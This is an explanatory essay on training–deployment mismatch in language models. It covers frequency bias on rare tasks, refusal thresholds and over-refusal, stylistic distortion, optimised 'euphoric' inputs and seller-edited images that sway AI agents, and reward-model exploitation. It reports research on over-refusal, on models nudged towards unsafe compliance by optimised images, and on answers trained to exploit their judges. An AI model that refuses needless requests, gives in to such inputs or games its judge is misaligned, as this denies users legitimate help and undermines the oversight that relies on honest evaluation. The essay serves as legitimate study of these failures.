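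The difficulty of the procedure can't explain why a shift of 2 is so much harder than shifts of 1 and 3. Frequency doesn't fully explain the results either. In C4, a public collection of web text, 13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents than C4.

They found similar gaps between other pairs of tasks:

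| Task | Common version | GPT-4 accuracy | Rare version | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forming acronyms | First letter of each word | 76% | Second letter of each word | 3% |
| Arithmetic | (9/5)x + 32, which turns Celsius into Fahrenheit | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Encoding English | Pig Latin | 39% | An invented variant with the ending "-uv" | 13% |

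Sorting also provided a control for the effect of reversing an order. GPT-4 had serious difficulty with a reversed order only where that order was also rare. C4 mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, it mentions descending order only about 1.5 times as often as ascending order, and GPT-4 sorted 80% of lists correctly in descending order and 82% in ascending order.

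### Correct answers that are unlikely text

Even on a familiar task, GPT-4 did worse when the correct answer was an unusual piece of text. McCoy and colleagues took ordinary sentences, replaced some words with improbable ones, and then shuffled the words to make the sentences even less likely. When decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4 got 51% of the ordinary sentences right and 13% of the least likely ones. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words fell from 97% for likely answers to 53% for unlikely ones. The probability of the input mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of likely sentences and 11% of unlikely ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference.

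McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of unlikely answers with Bayes' rule. The most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The left-hand factor measures how well an output fits the input, and the right-hand factor measures how common that output is in general. Only one sentence fits a given piece of cipher text, so in principle it should not matter how common that sentence is. But a model's estimate of the fit is imprecise. Suppose the estimate favours the correct but unusual sentence by 20 to 1 over a wrong, ordinary one that is 100 times as common. The product then favours the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. If the model decoded well enough to favour the correct sentence by 10,000 to 1, the product would favour it by 100 to 1. Greater skill can therefore hide the bias without removing it. The argument holds as long as the model behaves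 as if it multiplied the two factors, even if it does not actually do so.

Such errors are hard to notice because they look reasonable. When GPT-4 was given a shift cipher with a shift of 12 and asked to decode a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning, it produced a fluent sentence about not being prepared for the apocalypse. An agent copying an odd but correct file name could similarly replace it with a common name that it resembles.

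The tests give good evidence for two of Lea and colleagues' criteria. Failures are more common on rare material, and the sorting control suggests that frequency is responsible. The evidence on mechanism is weaker, because McCoy and colleagues could not retrain GPT-4 on a changed corpus.

### What remains of the effect

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems in writing before answering. It did far better than earlier models on the rare versions of tasks, and most of the gaps between common and rare versions disappeared. For example, it formed 100% of first-letter acronyms correctly and 99.9% of second-letter ones.

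Near-perfect scores can hide remaining differences, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again sorted the list better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded text shifted by 13 letters better than text shifted by 12 when the answer was an unlikely sentence. For acronyms, o1 generated many more reasoning tokens when using the second letter of each word than when using the first, even though its accuracy did not differ.

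The effect of unlikely answers persisted more clearly. On the cipher, o1's accuracy rose from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. This 45-point gap was larger than GPT-4's 38-point gap, although o1 did better at both ends. Training on scored tasks had evidently improved the decoding without removing the influence of the corpus.

Later studies find effects of corpus frequency when the input gives a model little evidence. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) examined the words "may" and "must". Most uses of "may" concern what is possible, as in "it may rain", while most uses of "must" concern obligation. Models trained to predict the next token in general text favoured the more common sense of each word, but only when the context did not settle the meaning. Bayes' rule predicts this, since strong evidence outweighs general frequency.

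*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models exactly restored 30.2% of the most frequent expressions, 19.5% of the mid-frequency ones and 9.9% of the rarest. Accuracy also depended on how the expression was scrambled. These figures are weaker evidence of bias than the cipher results, because a cipher contains everything needed to decode it, while nobody can reliably restore a set expression without having learned it.

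*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) tested whether models could predict a program's exit code, the number it returns when it stops. People wrote some of the programs, and others came from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs to test software. Every model that scored at least 45% on the human-written programs did worse on the random ones, by 13 to 40 percentage points. Random programs look unlike anything people write, but they may also be harder to follow, so their rarity may not explain the whole drop.

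### Rare programming languages, with and without tools

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five leading models on 80 short programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python or JavaScript. The models were also asked for solutions in five deliberately strange languages, such as Brainfuck, which has eight commands, and Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The code-sharing site GitHub has 340 to 60,000 times as many projects labelled Python as projects labelled with any one of these languages.

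Even when given the documentation, the models solved at most 11.2% of the problems in any of the strange languages. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points. In Whitespace and the other least common languages, between 70% and 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts failed before the program could start. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the model usually wrote valid code, but the code often carried out the wrong procedure.

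Rarity is only part of the explanation, because the inventors of these languages made them hard on purpose. The results confirm this, since the models didn't always do better in languages with more projects on GitHub. They did better in Befunge-98, which has 86 projects, than in Brainfuck, which has 2,028. They also solved a few problems in Shakespeare, which has 11 projects, but none in Whitespace, which has 125.

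Models scored much higher when they could work as agents. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested them on four of the five languages and let them edit files and run code without limit, with up to three submissions per problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. Both solved every problem in Whitespace.

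In the hardest languages, the two agents often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, which turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. In one case, Opus 4.6 wrote a Brainfuck program by hand that failed, then wrote a Python generator that produced a program 13 times as long, which passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method in Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved problems to 27 and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. JavaScript and Rust, two other widely used languages, worked nearly as well as Python for writing generators.

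Weaker agents did not manage this. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, solved 11.3% of the problems with the same tools. The six agents in the study had scored within 7 points of one another on a standard test of software repair, but here the best and worst were 88 points apart. A written description of the successful method barely helped the weaker agents. When given working Python code for building generators, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 went from 12 to 64 solved problems in Brainfuck, but the smaller Haiku 4.5 went only from 4 to 7.

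Rarity in the training data therefore no longer sets a fixed limit on what the best models can do, and models have even solved open problems in mathematics. On a rare task, an agent that can run its code and see the errors may need only more time. But rare tasks are still a weakness when an agent has to get something right without a test run, as with many irreversible actions.

### Why a good alarm gives false alarms

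Frequency also affects decisions about danger. Randolph Nesse, a founder of evolutionary medicine, used the smoke detector principle to explain why defences such as vomiting, fever and panic so often occur when there is nothing to defend against. People put up with a smoke alarm that goes off when they burn toast because missing a real fire would be much worse. Similarly, vomiting up a harmless meal wastes a little food, while keeping down a poisonous one may be fatal. Selection should therefore favour a defence that produces many false alarms.

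The best threshold follows from comparing expected costs. Let p be the probability of danger before any evidence arrives, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real danger. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is danger, divided by its probability if there is none. Raising the alarm has the lower expected cost when

likelihood ratio > (F / M) × (1 − p) / p.

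A chatbot makes a decision of this kind when it answers or refuses a request that might be dangerous. Suppose a harmful answer is 100 times as bad as a needless refusal. If half of the requests in training are dangerous, the threshold is 0.01, and the model should refuse even when the wording is 50 times as typical of harmless requests as of dangerous ones. If only one request in a thousand is dangerous, the threshold is about 10, and the model should answer unless the wording is at least ten times as typical of dangerous requests. The correct threshold rises by a factor of 999 even though the two errors are as bad as before.

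The consequences depend on how well the model can tell the two kinds of request apart. Imagine that it gives each request a danger score. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and those of dangerous requests form another of the same width, three standard deviations higher. The two thresholds then give these results for a million requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous:

| Threshold set for | Harmless requests refused | Dangerous requests answered | Total cost, in needless refusals |
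|---|---|---|---|
| Training, where half are dangerous | 51% | 0.1% | About 514,000 |
| Use, where one in 1,000 is dangerous | 1.2% | 23% | About 35,000 |

At these frequencies, a model that answered everything would have a total penalty of 100,000, which is lower than the penalty for a model whose rule for declining to answer was ideal for the training data.

### Over-refusal

Refusing harmless requests is called over-refusal. Current chatbots refuse far less than half of what people ask, because most requests look nothing like dangerous ones and developers also include harmless requests in training. The calculation is more relevant to borderline requests. Researchers usually measure over-refusal on harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

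A model that refuses many harmless questions that sound dangerous may have the wrong refusal threshold for the requests it receives in use. It may also be poor at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, and react to the word "kill" whatever follows it. Testers need to measure refusals of dangerous requests as well to distinguish these explanations. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, whereas a model that discriminates better can reduce both. These test sets also contain a far larger share of borderline questions than users ask, so a score on them doesn't estimate how often users will be refused.

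Some over-refusal would remain even if training matched use perfectly, just as some water fleas grow armour they turn out not to need. Only over-refusal beyond that level could be due to a mismatch between training and use.

A laboratory could test whether the base rate of dangerous requests causes over-refusal by training three copies of one model on the same requests in different proportions, with dangerous ones making up half, a tenth and a hundredth of the data. If the base rate matters as the formula predicts, copies trained on a smaller share of dangerous requests should answer more of the same borderline questions. If all three refuse equally often, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in judges who penalise any answer that sounds risky. Until someone separates these causes in a current model, the base rate is a plausible but unproven explanation of over-refusal.

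The harm from each kind of error can change along with the frequencies. After a needless refusal in a chat, the user usually loses only a moment rephrasing the question. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave them split between two places, so F is larger and the threshold should be higher. But an agent's actions can also do more harm than an answer, which raises M and lowers the threshold. Developers therefore can't assume that a threshold that worked in chat will suit an agent.

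### Headers, bullet points and semicolons

Changed frequencies may also explain part of the recognisable style of AI-written text. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features in 1,000 texts from each of 13 models and compared their rates with those in large samples of mostly human writing. On average, headers were about 169 times as common as in the samples, bullet points 31 times and the phrase "delve into" 37 times. Semicolons occurred at 3.2% of their rate in the samples, and em dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing, at 18%.

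Mahapatra attributes the pattern mainly to a shift in context. A corpus contains novels, forum arguments and news as well as explanations, but users mostly ask for explanations. Suppose explanatory documents make up 2% of a corpus and have 20 headers per 1,000 words, while everything else has 0.1. The corpus then averages about 0.5 headers per 1,000 words. If 90% of a model's output is explanatory, and the model uses headers exactly as often as human authors do in each kind of document, it will produce about 18 headers per 1,000 words. That is 36 times the corpus average, even though the model learned both kinds of writing accurately.

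This mechanism can multiply a feature's frequency by at most one divided by the share of the corpus in which the feature is common, or 50 in this example. It could make headers 169 times as common only if the relevant documents made up less than 0.6% of the corpus. Mahapatra therefore adds a second mechanism, in which structure reinforces itself. Once a model has written one header, the text so far resembles a document with headers, so another becomes more likely.

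The average for headers also depends heavily on one small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, which used them about 2,100 times as often as the baseline. If all 13 models count equally in the average, the other twelve averaged only about eight times the baseline, a difference that a shift of context could easily explain.

Whether post-training contributes to the distortion is less clear than Mahapatra suggests. Mahapatra compared four models before and after instruction training, found no statistically significant differences, and concluded that this training does not make the distortion worse. But the average amplification rose in three of the four pairs, and across all four it rose from about 7 times the baseline to 33 times. With so few pairs and such variable features, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The models without instruction training also departed from the baseline on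 most features, which suggests that post-training is not the only cause.

The baseline for header frequency is uncertain. Mahapatra had no access to the commercial models' training data and instead compared the models with the Pile, a public collection that may contain fewer headers than their real corpora. The baseline will shift further as model-written text enters later corpora. It would be better to compare the models' answers with people's answers to the same questions. If people's answers contain as many headers, the models have learned the style of explanations correctly and only write explanations more often than people do.

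## Exaggerated inputs that models prefer to anything in their training

Deployment can change how strong a familiar feature is as well as how often it occurs. Training data contain smiles, praise and bright colours only up to some intensity, and a person or program designing inputs can exceed it. The result may be a supernormal stimulus, which draws a stronger response than anything in the environment the model is adapted to.

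### A striped rod and a glowing tentacle

The best-known examples come from the Dutch ethologist Niko Tinbergen. A newly hatched herring gull gets food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot near the tip. In experiments published in 1950, Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck showed chicks model heads that differed in one feature at a time and counted the pecks. The colour of the head hardly mattered. Chicks pecked more at a bill with a spot than at a plain one, and more if the spot was red or stood out strongly against the bill. They also pecked more at long, thin bills. Tinbergen and Perdeck then combined these features in a thin red rod with three white bands near the end. The rod drew more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head.

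The rod counts as an exaggeration because it has stronger versions of the features that chicks respond to on a real bill, even though it looks nothing like a gull to people. Human impressions of resemblance are therefore a poor guide to supernormal stimuli, which have to be identified by how the animal responds to each feature separately.

Some predators may exploit such responses. The jellyfish *Olindias formosus* has tentacle tips that glow green in blue light. In *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, Haddock and Dunn (2015) put young rockfish in a tank with one of these jellyfish, which was kept behind a clear barrier. Under blue light, the fish struck at the barrier nearly seven times as often as when there was nothing or only a plain dome behind it. Under white or yellow light, the jellyfish made no significant difference. On coral reefs by day, wrasses and goatfish chased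 a green laser dot for many minutes, but at night, when the beam was much brighter against the dark, fish fled from it. Haddock and Dunn regard glowing lures as supernormal stimuli, but their tank experiment didn't compare the lure with real prey, so it shows only that the lure attracts fish.

### Why responses overshoot

One proposed cause is an open-ended response curve. *Endless forms of sexual selection* (Lindsay, Andersson and colleagues, 2019) calls a preference "open-ended" if it does not weaken anywhere in the range tested. If every bill a chick sees has a spot of roughly the same redness, a chick that pecks harder the redder the spot will eat as well as one that pecks hardest at exactly the right red, so selection does not favour the more precise rule.

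The other proposed cause is peak shift, which arises when an animal learns to tell two similar things apart. In 1959 Harley Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a 550-nanometre light and gave them nothing for pecking at a 555-nanometre one. The pigeons later pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour that had never brought them food but was further from the unrewarded light than the rewarded one was.

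A standard explanation, which the psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937, is that reward and its absence each leave an effect that spreads to similar stimuli. The response to a stimulus is the excitation minus the inhibition. Suppose excitation is centred on a value of 10, and inhibition is half as strong and centred on 8. If both are bell curves with a standard deviation of 2, the net response to a stimulus x is

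S(x) = e^(−(x − 10)²/8) − ½ e^(−(x − 8)²/8).

At 10, the value that brought the reward, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.30, so the response is 0.70. At 10.6, excitation has dropped only to 0.96 but inhibition has dropped to 0.21, so the response is about 0.74. Setting the slope of S to zero gives x − 10 = ½(x − 8)e^(−(x − 9)/2), which puts the peak close to 10.6. If inhibition were as strong as excitation, the peak would move to about 11.1.

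Peak shift favors exaggeration only up to a point. In this example, the response falls to 0.54 at 12 and 0.13 at 14, so a large exaggeration produces a weaker response than the original. Lindsay and colleagues also describe an area shift, in which the peak stays at the trained value but responses are stronger on one side of it. If researchers test only one exaggerated stimulus and it beats the natural one, they can't tell whether the response would eventually fall or keep rising with further exaggeration. They have to test several strengths, including very high ones.

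### What training leaves open

A language model's learned preferences have the same gap. If a judge compares answers by their warmth, on a scale from 0 to 10, and always picks the warmer one, then a score of r(x) = 0.5x, where x is warmth, fits the judge's choices. So does a score that follows the same line up to 10 and then falls at the same rate. Both give the same training loss because no training pair contains a value above 10.

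At a warmth of 30, the first rule gives a score of 15 and the second gives −5. The warmest answer in training scores 5 under both. By the formula for preference training, the exaggerated answer has a 99.995% probability of being preferred to that one under the first rule, and a 0.005% probability under the second. Because the training data fit both rules, which one the model learns depends on the network's design and its bias towards simple rules, and a straight line is simpler than a line with a bend. Reward models can score exaggerated answers too highly for the same reason.

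Inputs can also leave the training range without exaggerating anything recognisable. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. If a model's score depends on each number with a weight of only 0.001, changing every number by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score adds almost 2 points. No natural photograph contains such a pattern, so training has had no chance to correct the model's response to it. These pixel changes exploit a direction that training ignored, whereas increasing warmth from 10 to 30 extends a feature that the judge rewarded and so resembles Tinbergen's rod.

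### Cuckoo calls that failed

Exaggerating a signal works only on an animal that responds more strongly as the signal changes in that direction. A single young cuckoo in a reed warbler's nest begs so intensely that it stimulates its foster parents as much as a whole brood of warblers would. In other experiments, the calls of young cowbirds, which also grow up in other species' nests, made house wrens feed their chicks more often. The calls had the same effect on great tits, which cowbirds do not parasitise.

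In *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) predicted that cuckoo calls would make barn swallows feed their chicks more. The team worked in a part of north-eastern China where cuckoos rarely use swallow nests. At up to 93 nests, they filmed the parents for an hour at a time while a nearby speaker was silent, played the calls of swallow chicks, or played the calls of cuckoos raised by reed warblers. At 45 nests, they also played the calls of a cuckoo raised by swallows.

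Male swallows brought food less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during silence or swallow calls. Females also did so during the calls of warbler-raised cuckoos, but the other cuckoo recording had no significant effect on them. Tian and colleagues conclude that cuckoo calls are not a universal supernormal stimulus, and that behaviour adapted to a cuckoo's usual hosts may work badly on other species.

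The study is good evidence that these recordings did not raise feeding, but weaker evidence about why. Silence always came first, so the parents may have fed less later because the speaker had disturbed them. That would not explain why cuckoo calls did worse than swallow calls, since the recordings followed in random order. But the cuckoo calls were about 3.5 and 6.3 decibels quieter than the swallow calls, and loudness is one way cuckoos exaggerate. The swallow-raised cuckoo was also a single bird, recorded on a phone.

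Whether a stimulus is supernormal thus depends on the receiver and its history. Two language models trained on much the same web text should share many exaggerated preferences, as two reed warblers do, but models trained on very different data may not.

### Optimising inputs for a model

In *AI Wellbeing*, Ren, Li and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety (2026) searched for inputs that language models would choose over any natural alternative. They first gave models pairs of experiences, such as helping a user write a medical school acceptance letter or helping one fabricate an insurance claim, and made them choose. From many of these choices they calculated a utility, or preference score, for each experience. They then optimised some new inputs, called euphorics, to win these comparisons and others, called dysphorics, to lose them.

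For text, the optimiser is reinforcement learning. One model writes passages, the model under study compares each with a few reference items, and training makes the first model more likely to write the kind of passage the second prefers. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a self-updating buffer keeps pushing the search towards more extreme passages. That paper tests whether AI assistants will help someone build the dysphoric version of these inputs.

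For images, the program starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts every pixel slightly to raise the preference score. Ren and colleagues also optimised soft prompts, which are lists of numbers that go into a model in place of the numerical codes for words. A soft prompt need not correspond to any words.

*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a walk-through of the study, gives effect sizes for the images. In Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, an Alibaba model that reads text and images, an image's score started near −2, passed that of the best natural image at about step 75 of 500, and levelled off near +4.5. When models ranked 30 images with 644 written descriptions, the euphoric images ranked above 97% to 100% of the descriptions, including news that cancer had been cured. Dysphoric images ranked below 99% of the descriptions, including an asteroid destroying the Earth.

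People see only coloured static in these images, but the models described kittens, baby pandas, rainbows and a smiling woman holding a laughing baby. When shown dysphoric images, they described distorted faces, blood and worms.

With the images, models also rated their own wellbeing higher, at 6.5 rather than 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and answered open questions more positively. On a fixed set of realistic conversations, the share without clearly negative experiences rose from 79.3% to 96.3%. Scores on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming did not fall meaningfully, so the images had not simply confused the models.

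The most direct comparison with natural stimuli was a game with four unlabelled options. Each option showed an image from a different pool: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural or dysphoric. A model had to try each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, three Qwen models picked the euphoric option 61%, 78% and 82% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. They had learned from the images alone which option was euphoric, and they chose it more often than the one with pleasant natural images.

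The Center for AI Safety's newsletter about the work, *AISN #72*, calls such inputs AI "drugs", and the researchers compare the repeated choices to addiction. The game doesn't provide enough evidence for that comparison, because any successful learner returns to the best-scoring of four options, and the model gave up nothing by doing so. A better test would make the model give up more and more to choose the euphoric option, for instance by lowering its score on a task it had been told to complete.

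Ren and colleagues tested whether models would comply with unsafe requests in exchange for euphoric images, with dysphoric images as a threat and neutral images as a control. Models complied most when offered euphoric images, but the difference was below 5 percentage points in most cases and usually no more than 10, so safety training still outweighed the attraction of the images.

### A pleasant afternoon or a human life

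The optimised texts are easier to interpret than the images. One that Ren and colleagues produced for Qwen 2.5 72B begins "Warm sunlight filtering through leaves, gentle breeze, sound of children's laughter nearby". It then mentions fresh bread, soft grass, a loved one's hand, friends and a cup of tea, and ends with thirteen short expressions of contentment such as "safe" and "loved". Every element is common in human writing about happiness, but it is unusual to find so many together with no story or argument between them.

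The Center for AI Safety reports that models in contrived settings chose a euphoric text over saving a human life. It also reports that models preferred descriptions of a cosy afternoon to curing cancer, and ranked dysphoric inputs as worse than large-scale nuclear war.

These were hypothetical comparisons between descriptions, however, and no one's life depended on the models' choices. The wording may also matter a great deal. Someone asked which of two experiences is more pleasant might well pick the afternoon over a day of saving lives, without thinking it more important. The rankings show that a model's forced choices can differ from any sensible judgment of value, but they don't show that an agent would let someone die in order to read a description it ranked higher.

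Preferences for exaggerated inputs count against using choices to measure what is good for people or for models. *Machine Love* (2023) argues that engineered "super-stimuli" can attract people strongly without meeting their needs well. In its simulation, an agent with several needs moves around a grid of cells. In the harmful version, some cells attract the agent strongly but satisfy its needs slowly, so anyone who inferred the agent's interests from where it went would recommend more of those cells.

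### The comparison with adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2013 that tiny changes to pixels could make a network misclassify an image. The euphoric images come from the same family of methods, but they target a preference score instead of a label. A critic can therefore say that Ren and colleagues found an ordinary flaw in image processing and gave it an emotional name.

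They reply that the optimiser used only forced choices, yet several other measures changed too. Richard Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that the images also made models less likely to end a conversation. If an image had only triggered a quirk that made the model answer "A" instead of "B", the model's self-ratings and the tone of its writing should not have changed.

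This rules out a flaw confined to the final choice, but not an error earlier in processing. When a model reads an adversarial photograph of a cat as a dog, its answers about what the animal is, whether it barks and what it eats will all fit a dog, because they depend on the same misreading. Likewise, a model that reads an image of static as a laughing baby would rate the image higher, respond in a more positive tone and choose it more often. The models' descriptions of the images suggest that something like this happens.

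Misreading alone would not explain why the optimised images beat natural photographs of pleasant things, since an image mistaken for an ordinary kitten should do no better than a photograph of one. The optimised images may also activate the network's internal features for kittens and smiles more strongly than any photograph does. They would then be adversarial in their pixels and supernormal in their effect inside the model. Researchers could test this by recording those features while the model views thousands of natural photographs, then checking whether a euphoric image exceeds the highest value.

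Several measures that rise together are also weak evidence for a single state behind them, because they can still disagree about which situation is worst. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) respond to an objection by Xiao and colleagues that the same training process shapes a model and its signs of welfare, so developers can create or suppress those signs without meaning to. Jhaveri and colleagues repeatedly rejected the answers of Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, and compared the effects on several measures. All the measures moved towards distress, but an AI judge found the most frustration when answers to everyday requests were rejected, while the model's self-reported negative feeling was highest when its partner kept changing the demands.

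The philosopher Jeff Sebo raised a different doubt with Gioino. He asked whether a model expresses its own feelings or plays a character, representing what a helpful assistant would feel. The answer matters for AI welfare but much less for mismatch. If the character's preferences determine what an agent chooses, an exaggerated input can misdirect the agent whether or not it has feelings.

### Photographs edited to win

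Agents that shop or book travel will encounter exaggerated inputs made by sellers, and these inputs don't have to look like random noise. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading vision-language models on choosing products, houses, job candidates and hotels. Each task started from 100 images. The houses were all priced within half a standard deviation of the average, so the models chose between comparable buildings.

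An image-editing model changed features such as lighting, background and framing, with instructions to keep the object itself the same. In the team's method, three AI judges vote on two versions of a picture. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and the program discards votes that change with the order. It then uses the judges' comments to rewrite the editing instructions for the losing picture and holds another round. The process stops when the votes are close to even.

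Cherep and colleagues describe the choices with the formula used for reward models, so an edit that adds 1 point of utility to one of two evenly matched images raises its chance of being chosen from 50% to 73%. A single edit with a generic instruction to make the picture more appealing significantly shifted the models' choices, and repeated optimisation shifted them further. The effect weakened but did not disappear when the competing images were made more alike in background and other context before the model chose.

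The edited pictures also shifted the choices of 154 people in online experiments. They differ in this way from adversarial examples, whose changes people usually can't see. The effect on people also suggests that models learned the preference from captions, reviews and ratings by people who like well-lit rooms. These results don't yet show a supernormal response, because the editor produces plausible pictures and many real advertisements are just as polished. Showing one would require pushing the lighting or tidiness beyond anything in real advertisements and finding that models still preferred the more exaggerated pictures.

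Agents can also choose badly in response to ordinary inputs, such as the default options common on websites. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) gave models and people a game in which they could accept a preselected option without playing. Most of the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, accepted it far too readily, even when it was a poor choice.

Exaggeration may come later, through competition. Lindsay and colleagues argue that a receiver's bias is enough to start and drive the growth of an animal's ornaments, even if the receiver does not evolve in response. Sellers whose pictures win more sales from agents will make more pictures of that kind. They don't need to know which feature the agents respond to.

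### Telling an exaggeration from an arbitrary flaw

The difference between a supernormal stimulus and an arbitrary flaw lies in how the preference arose. In a supernormal response, training favoured more of some feature, and the preference continues past the strongest example. An arbitrary flaw involves a pattern that training neither favoured nor penalised. The two explanations make different predictions:

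| Test | Exaggerated natural feature | Arbitrary flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Increase one feature in steps, starting inside the natural range | Preference rises steadily and continues past the natural maximum | No steady rise; only particular combinations work |
| Rebuild the input with the same features but different details | Most of the effect remains | Most of the effect disappears |
| Show it to another model trained on similar data | It usually works there too | It may or may not work |
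| Train a copy on a wider range of the feature | The preferred strength changes with the range | No systematic change |

The euphoric images do badly on the third test. *AI "Euphorics" Experiments* reports that an image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another. This counts against a shared preference for exaggerated kittens. A successful transfer would have been only weak evidence for one, because ordinary adversarial images often transfer between image classifiers. The models may still share the preference and differ only in which pixels trigger it. The soft prompts cannot settle this, because they are written in numerical codes that differ from model to model.

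The optimised texts are better candidates for exaggerated inputs. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that machine-optimised prompts usually look like nonsense and consist mainly of punctuation and nouns that are rare in training data. The euphoric texts are readable and use common words. But part of this difference comes from the search method. When a language model writes the candidate texts, it tends to write sentences, so the search would seldom reach nonsense even if nonsense scored higher.

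Researchers could easily apply Tinbergen's procedure here. They could write passages with one, two, four, eight and sixteen pleasant details, keep the length constant with neutral text, and replace the bread and sunlight with other pleasures. If preference kept rising past the density found in human writing, whichever details they used, the texts would be supernormal in the same sense as the rod. If it peaked slightly above that density and then fell, peak shift would be the better explanation. If only the optimiser's exact wording worked, the texts would be closer to the static, however pleasant they are to read.

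## How training rewards answers that exploit the judge

In the experiments with optimised texts and edited photographs, a language model received a signal designed to attract it. In post-training, the model's answers are the signal and the judge receives them. If the judge responds too strongly to some feature, training will tend to produce answers that have it.

### Signals that fit an existing bias

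Animal signals can evolve in the same way. According to the sensory exploitation hypothesis, a signal evolves to fit a preference that its receivers already have for some other reason. Female guppies are attracted to the red fruit they eat, and male guppies have red spots that catch the females' attention. In some fish of the subfamily Goodeinae, females look for yellow worms, and males have a yellow band on the tail. The female's response helps her find food, but a male can trigger it without giving her any.

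The hypothesis requires that the preference evolved before the signal. Nobody can test extinct ancestors, so biologists check whether living species that lack the signal still share the preference. For example, female túngara frogs and their close relatives prefer complex calls whether or not males of their own species make them. Mizuno and Soma (2023), in *Pre-existing visual preference for white dot patterns in estrildid finches*, ran such a test on a family of 134 bird species, about a quarter of which have white dots on their plumage.

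Mizuno and Soma showed 95 birds from 12 species a pattern of white dots and a pattern of white stripes, and counted how often each bird looked at each. Hungry birds directed about 61.5% of their looks at the dots, and whether their own species had dotted plumage made no significant difference. When the birds had food, the figure was 56.1%, which could be due to chance. The family's common ancestor probably had no dots, so Mizuno and Soma conclude that the preference came before the plumage, perhaps from searching the ground for seeds. The evidence is modest, since the confidence interval for hungry birds starts at 50.7%, barely above an even split. The birds had also eaten seeds all their lives, so they may have learned the preference, and the study measured where they looked, not which mates they chose.

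### How a cue comes apart from quality

A judge can rarely observe the quality of an answer directly. Someone comparing two answers about tax law may not know the law, and may rely on cues such as length, a confident tone and agreement with what she already believes. Before preference training, these cues may accompany quality in a model's answers often enough to be useful. Preference training then favours answers that show the cues, including some poor ones. Many more possible answers sound confident than are correct, so a confident answer is easier to find than a correct one.

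The first mismatch is between the judge and the answers it scores. Its rule suited the answers it learned from, but it now receives answers that training has selected for their effect on that rule. Meanwhile, the model adapts to the judge, and a second mismatch appears when the model's answers go to people or programs that gain nothing from the cues the judge rewards.

A short calculation shows how quickly an exploit can spread. With the usual penalty for drifting from the model's earlier behaviour, the ideal result of training against a reward r is

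p_new(y) = p_old(y) × e^(βr(y)) / Z,

where p_old(y) is the original probability of answer y, β grows as the penalty weakens, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose 99.9% of the original answers are ordinary and score 1, while 0.1% exploit the judge and score 5. Exploits make up about 5% of the new answers at β = 1, 75% at β = 2 and more than 99% at β = 3. Yet a developer who read 200 of the original answers would have an 82% chance of seeing no exploit at all.

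Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in a 2022 study of scaling laws for reward model over-optimisation. They used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained other reward models on its labels, and then optimised answers to score highly on those models. The gold score rose at first, then fell predictably as the answers moved further from those of the original model. Researchers still use this setup because it lets them measure "true" quality without asking people.

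### The biases reward models start with

Reward models are the easiest judges to examine because researchers can get any number of scores from them. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten leading open reward models to score one-token answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

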